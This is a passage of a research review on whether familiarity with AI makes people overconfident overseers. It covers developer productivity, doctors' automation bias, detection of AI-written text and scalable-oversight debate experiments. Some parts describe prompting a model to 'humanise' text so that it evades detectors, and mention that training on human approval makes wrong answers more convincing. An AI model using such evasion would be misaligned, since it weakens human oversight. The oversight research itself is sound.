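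People who used AI more or had more experience with AI tools reported larger gains in value. They may actually gain more, since practice should help and those who benefit most have the most reason to keep using AI. They may also overstate their gains more. The survey did not measure what people produced, so its results can't show which explanation is right. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions, and could see published work from two of them. It was confident that both had overstated the increase.

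METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards the view that this made their estimates more accurate. They might instead have overcorrected, or AI might help less with their kind of work. If METR's guess is right, knowing about a specific error people make with AI may improve their estimates in a way that general experience does not.

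### Time saved on simple tasks

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on much smaller tasks. Some were as easy as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, and none took more than a few minutes. The AI help came from a chatbot running GPT-4o.

In one experiment, one group predicted how long a set of tasks would take, and another group did them. The researchers randomly assigned each person in the second group to work alone or with a chatbot.

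| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their times without AI well, and almost all of their error was in predicting their times with it. They seem to have overlooked the work of using the chatbot. Writing prompts took 48.7 seconds on average, and reading and using the answers took another 37.6. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. However, everyone in the AI group had to use the chatbot, even to add two numbers, which some people would sensibly have done without it.

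People who could choose whether to use AI used it on 47 percent of tasks. When a separate group was asked how they would prefer to do each task, 33 percent of their choices favoured AI. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But a stated preference isn't quite a prediction, and the researchers didn't compare each person's stated choices with what that person later did.

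The last experiment comes closest to the question of familiarity. The researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. They also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Working alone was generally faster on tasks like these.

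Because assignment was random, brief use of AI must have caused the increase in later use. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could be simple inertia, and they measured it only minutes later. Two small tasks are also weak evidence about a developer who has used agents every day for a year and has had many more chances to notice when the agents waste time.

### Misjudging speed and misjudging oversight

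A person can overestimate how much time AI saves without overestimating how many of its errors they catch, and vice versa. The projects in the 2025 trial had strict standards, and the code they accepted rarely contained mistakes. If the developers lost time because they checked AI's code carefully, and later forgot how long the checking took, they would have overestimated their speed while overseeing the AI well. Someone who approves everything without reading it could save time and know it, but miss most of the errors.

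Researchers would have to show that the same developers tend to overestimate both their speed with AI and how many faults they catch before inferring one mistake from the other. They could plant faults in developers' AI-assisted work, count how many each developer catches, and ask each to estimate that number and the time saved. If those who overestimated their speed also overestimated their catch rate, the two mistakes would probably have a common cause, such as a generally rosy view of the tool. To show that familiarity contributes, researchers would also need evidence that both mistakes grow as people gain experience with AI, which none of the studies of speed establishes for long-term users.

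A less direct connection requires no such correlation. A team that overestimates the time AI saves may take on more AI-written code and set aside too few hours to review it. Its reviewers could then miss more faults, even if each of them judged their own checking accurately.

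## Doctors trained in AI and doctors who use it routinely

Medical researchers can often check doctors' judgments against known answers, and can compare junior doctors with senior ones. They have found that doctors who had taken a course on AI still followed wrong advice from AI, and that senior doctors resisted it better than junior ones. In one study, specialists who used AI routinely became worse at working without it, but two other studies did not find this. Only some of these studies measured doctors' confidence, and none tracked how it changed as they gained experience with AI.

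### A 20-hour course and deliberate errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive access to sound recommendations. For the other half, they put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

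| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate how much the flawed advice lowered accuracy, because the second group also got sound advice on three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62 percent of the cases where the advice contained errors (90.5 − 2 × 14.4).

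The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to automation bias, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost twice as much, or they might have lost less if the course gave people a false sense of security. To find out, researchers would have to assign the course at random and then give both trained and untrained doctors some wrong advice.

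The trial also had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap could come from doctors who would have got a case wrong alone and did not get good advice. Each group had 22 people, too few to show much about whether experienced doctors resisted the errors better.

### Junior and senior radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing what a breast image shows. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The very experienced group averaged over 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

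| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most senior radiologists were right more than twice as often as the most junior, but they still got more than half of their ratings wrong. Only five radiologists were in the most senior group.

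A hospital that looked only at overall scores could easily miss this difference. If a system were wrong once in 100 mammograms and radiologists responded as they did in this study, inexperienced radiologists would be right 79 percent of the time and very experienced ones 82 percent.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures don't carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how many they would have got wrong anyway.

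A newer experiment with a commercial AI tool did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The test set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught 71 percent of these (about ten) alone but only 39 percent (five or six) with the tool.

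Readers did better with the tool when it wrongly flagged healthy tissue, correctly clearing 39 percent of those cases with it and 21 percent without it. The harm came when the tool failed to mark a cancer, which readers seem to have taken as reassurance. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less at these images than when working alone. These missed cancers are much like faults in code that passes its tests, because nothing alerts the reviewer to either.

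Other experiments also suggest that clinical experience offers some protection against wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21 percent, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Resistance to the wrong advice increased with clinical experience.

However, doctors who resist AI advice don't necessarily judge it well. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised, and they weren't good at telling when they should. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10 percent. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 82 of 569 cases, or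 14 percent.

Experiments with many planted errors can also make AI advice seem more harmful than it is in practice. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* tested a tool on real cases with inexperienced residents. The tool led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1 percent of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5 percent. Following the advice helped more often than it hurt, which makes it harder for residents to notice the exceptions.

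### Radiologists' confidence and what they gain from AI

These experiments all concern what doctors decided. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) also uses data on how sure doctors were. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and gave the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib.

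Martin converted each probability into a verdict and a confidence. For example, a 20 percent chance of a fracture became a verdict of no fracture with 80 percent confidence. A verdict counted as right if it matched the average opinion of five experts. Martin scored each radiologist's calibration without AI as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, with a smaller gap meaning better calibration. To limit regression to the mean, Martin measured accuracy and calibration for each patient using only the radiologist's other patients.

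AI raised the radiologists' average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.1 to 90.6 percent. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 0.49 points. So a radiologist of average accuracy would gain about 1 point if they were one standard deviation better calibrated than average, and almost nothing if they were one standard deviation worse. People who know how often they are wrong may be better at deciding when to defer to the AI.

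This association is fairly fragile. When the experiment's three designs were analyzed separately, it was significant only in the one where radiologists saw the AI's prediction on a second look at the same X-ray. It was also no longer significant when Martin measured calibration another common way, by comparing confidence with accuracy within ten bands of confidence. And because calibration was not randomly assigned, something else about the better-calibrated radiologists could explain their larger gains.

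The results also contain information about skill and self-knowledge. Being one standard deviation more accurate went with a gain that was 0.339 points smaller, or 0.685 points smaller among radiologists with similar calibration. In a linear regression, the two figures differ only because accuracy and calibration are related. If k is the number of standard deviations by which calibration improves for each standard deviation of accuracy, then

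−0.339 = −0.685 + 0.493 k

which gives k ≈ 0.70. More accurate radiologists were therefore much better calibrated. Part of this is arithmetic, because accuracy is one half of the gap. If two radiologists are both 95 percent sure on average, the one who is right 92 percent of the time has a smaller gap than the one who is right 88 percent of the time, even if neither has any special insight.

Average calibration also doesn't measure sensitivity, meaning whether radiologists know which of their verdicts are wrong. Martin measured calibration without AI, so its results describe how well radiologists judge their own reading, which may differ from how well they judge their oversight of an AI system.

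### Confidence when AI helps

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) comes closer to measuring sensitivity. Eleven radiologists and an AI model assessed brain tumours with and without each other's support. Without support, their high-confidence answers were right 16 percentage points more often than their low-confidence ones. With support, the difference grew to 33 points. These averages include the AI model's answers, but they suggest that AI support made the radiologists' confidence more informative. ChatGPT did not have this effect on the people solving logic problems in the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues. A plausible reason is that radiologists who have formed their own opinion can treat the AI's agreement or disagreement as evidence, while someone who pastes the question into ChatGPT has no opinion to compare with its answer.

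AI can also change how sure junior doctors feel even when it doesn't change their decision. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents each assess 223 breasts (2,230 readings). Four weeks later, the residents saw their first answers again together with the AI's output. They changed their rating in 9.7 percent of readings and their confidence in 19.2 percent. They changed one or both in 24.3 percent, so in about 15 percent of readings only their confidence changed.

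Confidence rose more often than it fell. Some of the increase may have been justified, because the share of suspicious cases that residents recognised, measured against two experts' ratings, rose from 72 to 82 percent. But no group reread the images without AI, so a second look could have produced some of the rise in both confidence and recognition. Cîrlig and colleagues recommend attention to confidence calibration when residents train with AI.

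Evidence is mixed on whether doctors' confidence tracks their accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on ear infections. The most experienced group was both the most accurate and the most confident, and participants were more confident in the diagnosis they most often got right. The fictitious AI support raised confidence slightly. By contrast, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which physicians' confidence was unrelated to either their accuracy or the difficulty of the case.

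Doctors can also misjudge the AI. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians in Japan had to judge whether to trust a diagnostic system in each of 20 cases, and they judged correctly 61.5 percent of the time. They made the right diagnosis in 54.5 percent of the cases where they had judged the AI correctly and in 20.8 percent of the others, though this could be because some cases made both tasks easier. Having to judge the AI did not improve diagnosis overall. These physicians got 41.5 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 46 percent for another ten who did not have to judge it.

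### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

Long use of AI could also make doctors overconfident if their skill declines and they don't notice. The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

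*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. In unaided examinations, they found adenomas 28.4 percent of the time (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent of the time (145 of 648) in the three months after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

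The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. But they compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, and other things changed between the periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients may have differed in other ways, and busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

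The examinations done with AI raise the same doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than in unaided examinations before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become less attentive without AI making up for it, but a change in the patients or the working conditions could have produced the same pattern.

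In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that performance fell but object to calling it simply a loss of skill. They argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials.

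Mori also worked on a separate trial in Norway, which began in 2021 and used a different AI tool. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) follows 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

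| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by up to 24 percent, but a loss as large as the estimated 31 percent fall in Poland seems unlikely.

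Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But Japanese doctors in Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also alternated between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline over three years. They may have improved with practice, which could have hidden some loss.

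The studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same. If doctors mainly became worse at spotting small growths, the Norwegian researchers would have missed it, because they counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more.

The Japanese data have also raised the worry that AI distracts doctors while they use it. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), point out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. They suggest that doctors were concentrating on trivial growths the AI had marked. *Reply to Henry and East* argues that differences between the patients are a likelier explanation, because the numbers are small and the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across.

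### Whether doctors would notice a loss of skill

Doctors who lose skill become overconfident only if they don't lower their opinion of their own ability to match. An endoscopist who knows that she now finds fewer adenomas without AI has lost skill, but she judges her own ability as accurately as before. None of the colonoscopy studies asked doctors to estimate their own detection rate, so the studies can't show whether any doctors became overconfident.

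Doctors would probably miss a decline of this size. An endoscopist doesn't see the adenomas she overlooks, and a cancer that grows from one may not appear for years. Tracking her own detection rate would not help her much either. If her true rate fell from 28 to 22 percent and she compared 100 examinations before AI with 100 after, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, as large as the decline. Budzyń and Romańczyk, who work at one of the centres, told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's site, that they had expected a small effect at most.

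Researchers could test this cheaply by asking endoscopists to estimate the share of their unaided examinations in which they find an adenoma, once before a clinic introduces AI and again some months later. If the actual rate fell across many doctors but their estimates stayed the same, routine use of AI would have made them overconfident. If their estimates fell too, the doctors would be less skilled but would know when to ask for help.

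## Heavy AI users recognising AI-written text

Familiarity with AI seems to make people much better at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had nine freelancers judge newspaper and magazine articles. The five who often used AI for writing were right about 95 percent of the time on the first set of articles. The other four were right about 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, but felt almost as confident as the frequent users, so in this study the people with less experience were the ones who overrated themselves.

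### Nine readers and 300 articles

The researchers collected 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications. They had an AI model write a counterpart to each one, using the same title and subtitle and running to about the same length. They divided the 300 articles into five sets of 60. For each article, readers judged whether a human or an AI wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph.

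All nine people read the first set, for which GPT-4o had written the AI articles.

| | Five frequent users | Four others |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles caught | 93% | 57% |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 3% | 52% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.03 |

Only the five frequent users, whom the researchers call experts, read the other four sets. In one, the researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased sentence by sentence. In the last, they "humanised" the text by telling OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid the signs of AI writing that the experts had listed. The table gives the share of AI articles caught in each set, with two commercial detectors for comparison.

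| AI articles written by | Average expert | Experts' majority vote | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 74% | 100% | 47% | 97% |

The majority vote never flagged a human article, and its only mistake in 300 articles was missing an AI one. Pangram caught as many AI articles overall but wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the human ones. The open-source detectors did far worse on humanised text, and one caught only 7 percent of it.

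Voting worked so well because the experts tended to make different mistakes. On average, an expert was wrong about 9 percent of the articles. If five such people made their mistakes independently, the share of articles on which at least three were wrong would be

10(0.09)³(0.91)² + 5(0.09)⁴(0.91) + (0.09)⁵ ≈ 0.006

or about two articles in 300, close to the one they actually got wrong.

The vote also hid the failure of one expert, who caught 93 percent of the paraphrased articles but only 17 percent of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the humanised ones. The other four caught between 87 and 100 percent of the humanised articles.

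Automatic detectors have improved since then. Epoch AI tested 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The Decoder reports that all three were almost flawless on plain AI text but missed up to one in five texts in which a model imitated a particular author's style.

### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 percent. They knew which words AI models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they noticed that the models often listed things in threes. They also noticed subtler signs, such as quotations that all sounded alike and a lack of surprise or humour.

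The other readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true.

No expert noticed every sign of AI writing. Only one noticed the recurring names, although about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included an Emily or a Sarah. The expert who failed to recognise o1-pro's writing had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

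### Whether the experts' confidence was justified

The experts' high confidence matched their high accuracy on the first set. The other readers were about 42 percentage points less accurate, but their average confidence was only about a third of a point lower on the five-point scale.

The experts also became less sure when the task got harder. Their average confidence was between 4.38 and 4.48 on the first three sets and 4.21 on o1-pro's articles. It fell again on the humanised articles, where they gave the lowest possible confidence rating 15 percent of the time. Their average accuracy was between 92 and 95 percent on the first three sets, 88 percent on o1-pro's articles and 83 percent on the humanised articles.

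These averages show that the experts could tell the set was hard, but not that they could tell which of their verdicts were wrong. To show that, Russell and colleagues would have had to compare each expert's confidence in right and wrong verdicts, for example with an AUC. The most interesting case is the expert who missed all 30 humanised articles, because someone whose method has stopped working may not feel any less sure.

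### How the researchers chose the experts

The researchers selected the five experts for skill, so the experts were not typical heavy users. One had scored highest in a five-person pilot. The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used AI, had edited AI-written text and had worked as writers or editors. They gave these recruits five articles that most of the pilot group had got wrong. Five recruits got at least four right, and four of those five then scored at least 90 percent on the first full set.

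Only four of ten recruits with the right background qualified, so the experts' 93 percent is weak evidence of how well the average heavy user would do. Four out of ten is still impressive, since guessing is very unlikely to produce a score of 90 percent on 60 articles. But the evidence that using AI for writing caused the skill is weaker than it appears in the table. Counting the pilot, five of the eleven people who often used AI for writing qualified, and none of the other four did. If the skill had nothing to do with using AI for writing, all five qualifiers would still come from the group of eleven about 15 percent of the time.

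General skill with text probably doesn't explain the difference, because three of the four other readers also wrote or edited for a living. The fourth used AI every day, but not for writing, so the kind of use may matter more than the amount.

The researchers never told the experts which articles they had got wrong, so feedback during the study can't explain their accuracy. But the experts had probably received plenty of feedback before it. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts knows that ChatGPT wrote them, so after a few hundred drafts they have seen many correctly labelled examples.

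### Larger studies of ordinary users

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with professional editors and current models. Larger studies of unselected people find that using AI helps much less, or not at all.

In the most recent of these studies, *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 3,824 participants a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some participants had to pick out the AI's answer and others the human's. Both tasks were harder with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. Participants' d′, a measure of how well they told the answers apart that is zero for guessing, fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they looked for the AI's answer and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human's.

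Frequent chatbot users were no better than others at telling GPT-4's answers from people's. With GPT-5, they did better when looking for the AI's answer but not when looking for the human's. This is weak support for a real skill, which should help with both tasks because identifying one of the two answers also identifies the other. The researchers found a plausible reason for the advantage. Participants in general still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. Frequent users looking for the AI's answer relied instead on punctuation and typing errors, which did distinguish GPT-5's answers from people's.

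In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether 254 Czech speakers could tell which of two passages, each about 100 words long, GPT-4o had written. Those who got no feedback during the test were right 55 percent of the time, and how often they used AI did not predict their accuracy. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a twofold difference, in either direction, in the odds of a right answer between people at opposite ends of the eight-point scale of AI use.

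When these participants gave their highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because they expected the more readable passage to be the human one, but usually found the AI's passage more readable. A second group, who were told the right answer after each pair, were right 65 percent of the time and did well when they were most confident. This suggests that the experts in the smaller study benefited from knowing who had written the texts they worked on, rather than from simply using AI.

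In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 300 British adults tried to tell real product reviews from fake ones written by ChatGPT. They were right 50.8 percent of the time and were overconfident. Traits linked to familiarity with language models predicted neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The real reviews averaged about 36 words, and the researchers had told ChatGPT to include slang and spelling mistakes, so experienced users had little to notice.

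Two other studies also found that most people are poor at recognising AI-written text. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), the 214 participants were right about 59 percent of the time and hardly improved with practice. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts and concluded that people could not tell which ones a model had written.

Earlier Turing tests, in which people judge whether they are chatting with a person or a machine, gave inconsistent results about who judges more accurately. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people who claimed to know more about language models were more accurate, but those who used chatbots more often were not. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), only age predicted accuracy. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found no personal characteristic that predicted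 it. In that last experiment, people who held the conversation themselves were more accurate when they felt more confident, but confidence went with slightly lower accuracy among people who only read the transcripts, which is the position of monitors who review logs.

One result does agree with the small study of experts. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Silva and colleagues found that even experienced members of journals' editorial boards struggled to identify AI-written papers, but those who had used language models were more accurate.

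### AI-generated portraits

In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 people each judge whether 20 portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. Half were real. On average, participants were right 85 percent of the time. They then reported how often they encountered AI and how confident they were in their ability to detect it.

People with more exposure to AI were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 among those using phones and 0.13 among those using computers. Much of this may reflect age, since younger people were both more exposed and more accurate. The link among phone users shrank to 0.07 once the researchers accounted for age, confidence and other factors.

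Confidence predicted accuracy better, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.27, so people had some idea of how good they were. The researchers did not report whether people with more exposure were more confident than equally accurate people with less, which would have been a sign of overconfidence.

### Why familiarity helps with style but not with correctness

AI-written text has recurring surface features that reveal its origin. Zhao and colleagues used only correct answers, so nobody could identify the AI by its mistakes. Even so, a simple statistical model based on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could tell AI answers from human ones 98 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5. Someone who has read hundreds of texts and knows which ones came from an AI can learn the same patterns.

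A wrong answer usually has no such pattern. If a model reports that a company's sales rose by 14 percent when they rose by 11, the sentence reads just like a correct one, so having read many similar sentences doesn't help. The reader has to check the figure. The experts in the study of articles rarely needed to do this, and only 7 percent of their explanations mentioned factual accuracy.

Users also find out whether an answer was correct much less often than whether an AI wrote it, and they don't always find out even that. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people overrate their ability to spot fakes because they remember the ones they caught and never notice the ones that fooled them. This is only a hypothesis, but it could explain why seeing AI content online helps less than producing it oneself.

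Some errors, such as invented references, have recurring, visible signs. But most faults in working code are specific to the task, which may be why experience with agents had no measured effect on finding them.

Even where familiarity helps people recognise AI-written text, the signs they rely on can disappear. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two people were good at spotting AI-written survey answers, probably because the respondents had not tried to disguise them, and predicts that this will work only for now. New models can lack the old signs even when no one is trying to deceive. An overseer who learned to recognise patterns in an older model's writing may stay just as confident after those patterns disappear, as the expert who missed every humanised article may have done.

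## Human judges in scalable oversight experiments

Overseers usually have to judge whether an answer is right, regardless of who wrote it, and often can't check it themselves. Scalable oversight researchers deliberately put people in this position. In several experiments, judges who heard two opposing advisers were more accurate and better calibrated than judges who heard only one. But none of these teams appears to have compared judges by their knowledge of AI or experience with AI tools. This is the main gap in the direct evidence on whether familiarity makes overseers overconfident.

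### The usual set-up

A judge has to answer a question without the information or expertise it calls for. The researchers know the right answer, so they can score the judge. The judge gets help from an AI system, or from a person playing the part of one, in one of three forms:

- an assistant, which tries to help but makes mistakes;
- a single adviser, which argues for one answer that the researchers have picked at random;
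- a debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers.

Researchers use debate in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side usually wins. The single adviser, called a consultant, mainly serves as a comparison. With two possible answers, the adviser is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says this setup can induce automation bias.

The single adviser also represents a worst case of training on human approval, which can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to raters.

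### People assisted by a chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first of these experiments to record confidence. It used an ordinary chatbot and a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. Another had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it all. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then 100 without it.

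The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, alone | 57% | 54% | 6 points |
| Exam questions, with chatbot | 75% | 80% | 12 points |
| Story questions, alone | 49% | 38% | 17 points |
| Story questions, with chatbot | 77% | 75% | 7 points |

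People did much better with the chatbot than they did alone. They also did better than the chatbot alone, which scored at best 66 percent on the exam questions and 67 percent on the stories. But with the chatbot they became slightly overconfident on the exam questions, while they lost most of their underconfidence on the stories. The difference is likely because they could check claims about a story. Several asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. On the exam questions, they had little way to check plausible claims and sometimes accepted false ones.

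Combining several people's answers made the overconfidence worse. The researchers multiplied the probabilities that four participants gave to each answer, as if their judgments were independent. With this method, four people who are each 80 percent sure of the same answer have a combined confidence of more than 99.9 percent. The combined confidence reached its maximum of 99 percent on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but the group was right on only 81 percent of those. The four had all consulted the same chatbot, so they probably shared some of its mistakes.

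Practice hardly improved participants' accuracy with the chatbot, which rose by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the work, even though they saw the right answer after every question. They did learn to trust the chatbot on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and some learned to ask about each answer separately after resetting the conversation. Some of this knowledge may have helped too early to show up in a comparison of halves. The estimate is also imprecise, since eight people answering 50 questions in each half gives a standard error of at least 3 percentage points. Bowman and colleagues did not report whether calibration changed with practice.

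The researchers started with ten participants and excluded the best performer in each group, leaving eight. Both had done better alone than the chatbot did, and the sandwiching design requires participants who do worse than the model. The results therefore don't show how the chatbot would affect the confidence of people who don't need its help.

### One adviser or two debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared single advisers with debates. Their 19 participants, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns as judges and advisers. The judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story that only the advisers could read. Advisers could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either asked for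 another round or stopped. In some sessions, GPT-4 played the advisers.

| Advice from | Sessions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 96 | 74% | 17 points |
| Two people debating | 154 | 84% | 11 points |
| GPT-4 as single adviser | 76 | 80% | 17 points |
| GPT-4 debating itself | 87 | 78% | 16 points |

Debate clearly helped human judges only when the debaters were also human. GPT-4 defended wrong answers poorly and kept repeating quotations, so a single GPT-4 adviser did not mislead judges much, and adding a GPT-4 opponent to argue against it did little to help them.

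Judges who were 90 to 100 percent sure were overconfident in all four conditions. In human debates, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right 88 percent of the time. Judges who were less than 90 percent sure tended to be underconfident after human debates but overconfident after hearing one human adviser.

The scoring rule shows how much this cost them. A judge who gave the right answer probability p and asked for t more rounds scored

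log₂(p) − 0.05t

so putting 90 percent on the right answer cost 0.15 points and putting 10 percent on it cost 3.3. A judge could get −1 just by saying "50 percent" and stopping at once. Judges with one human adviser averaged −1.24. Their sessions lasted four rounds on average, so the charge for extra rounds explains at most 0.20 of that, which leaves about −1.04 for the probabilities alone. Someone who was right 74 percent of the time and always said "74 percent" would have scored

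0.74 log₂(0.74) + 0.26 log₂(0.26) ≈ −0.83

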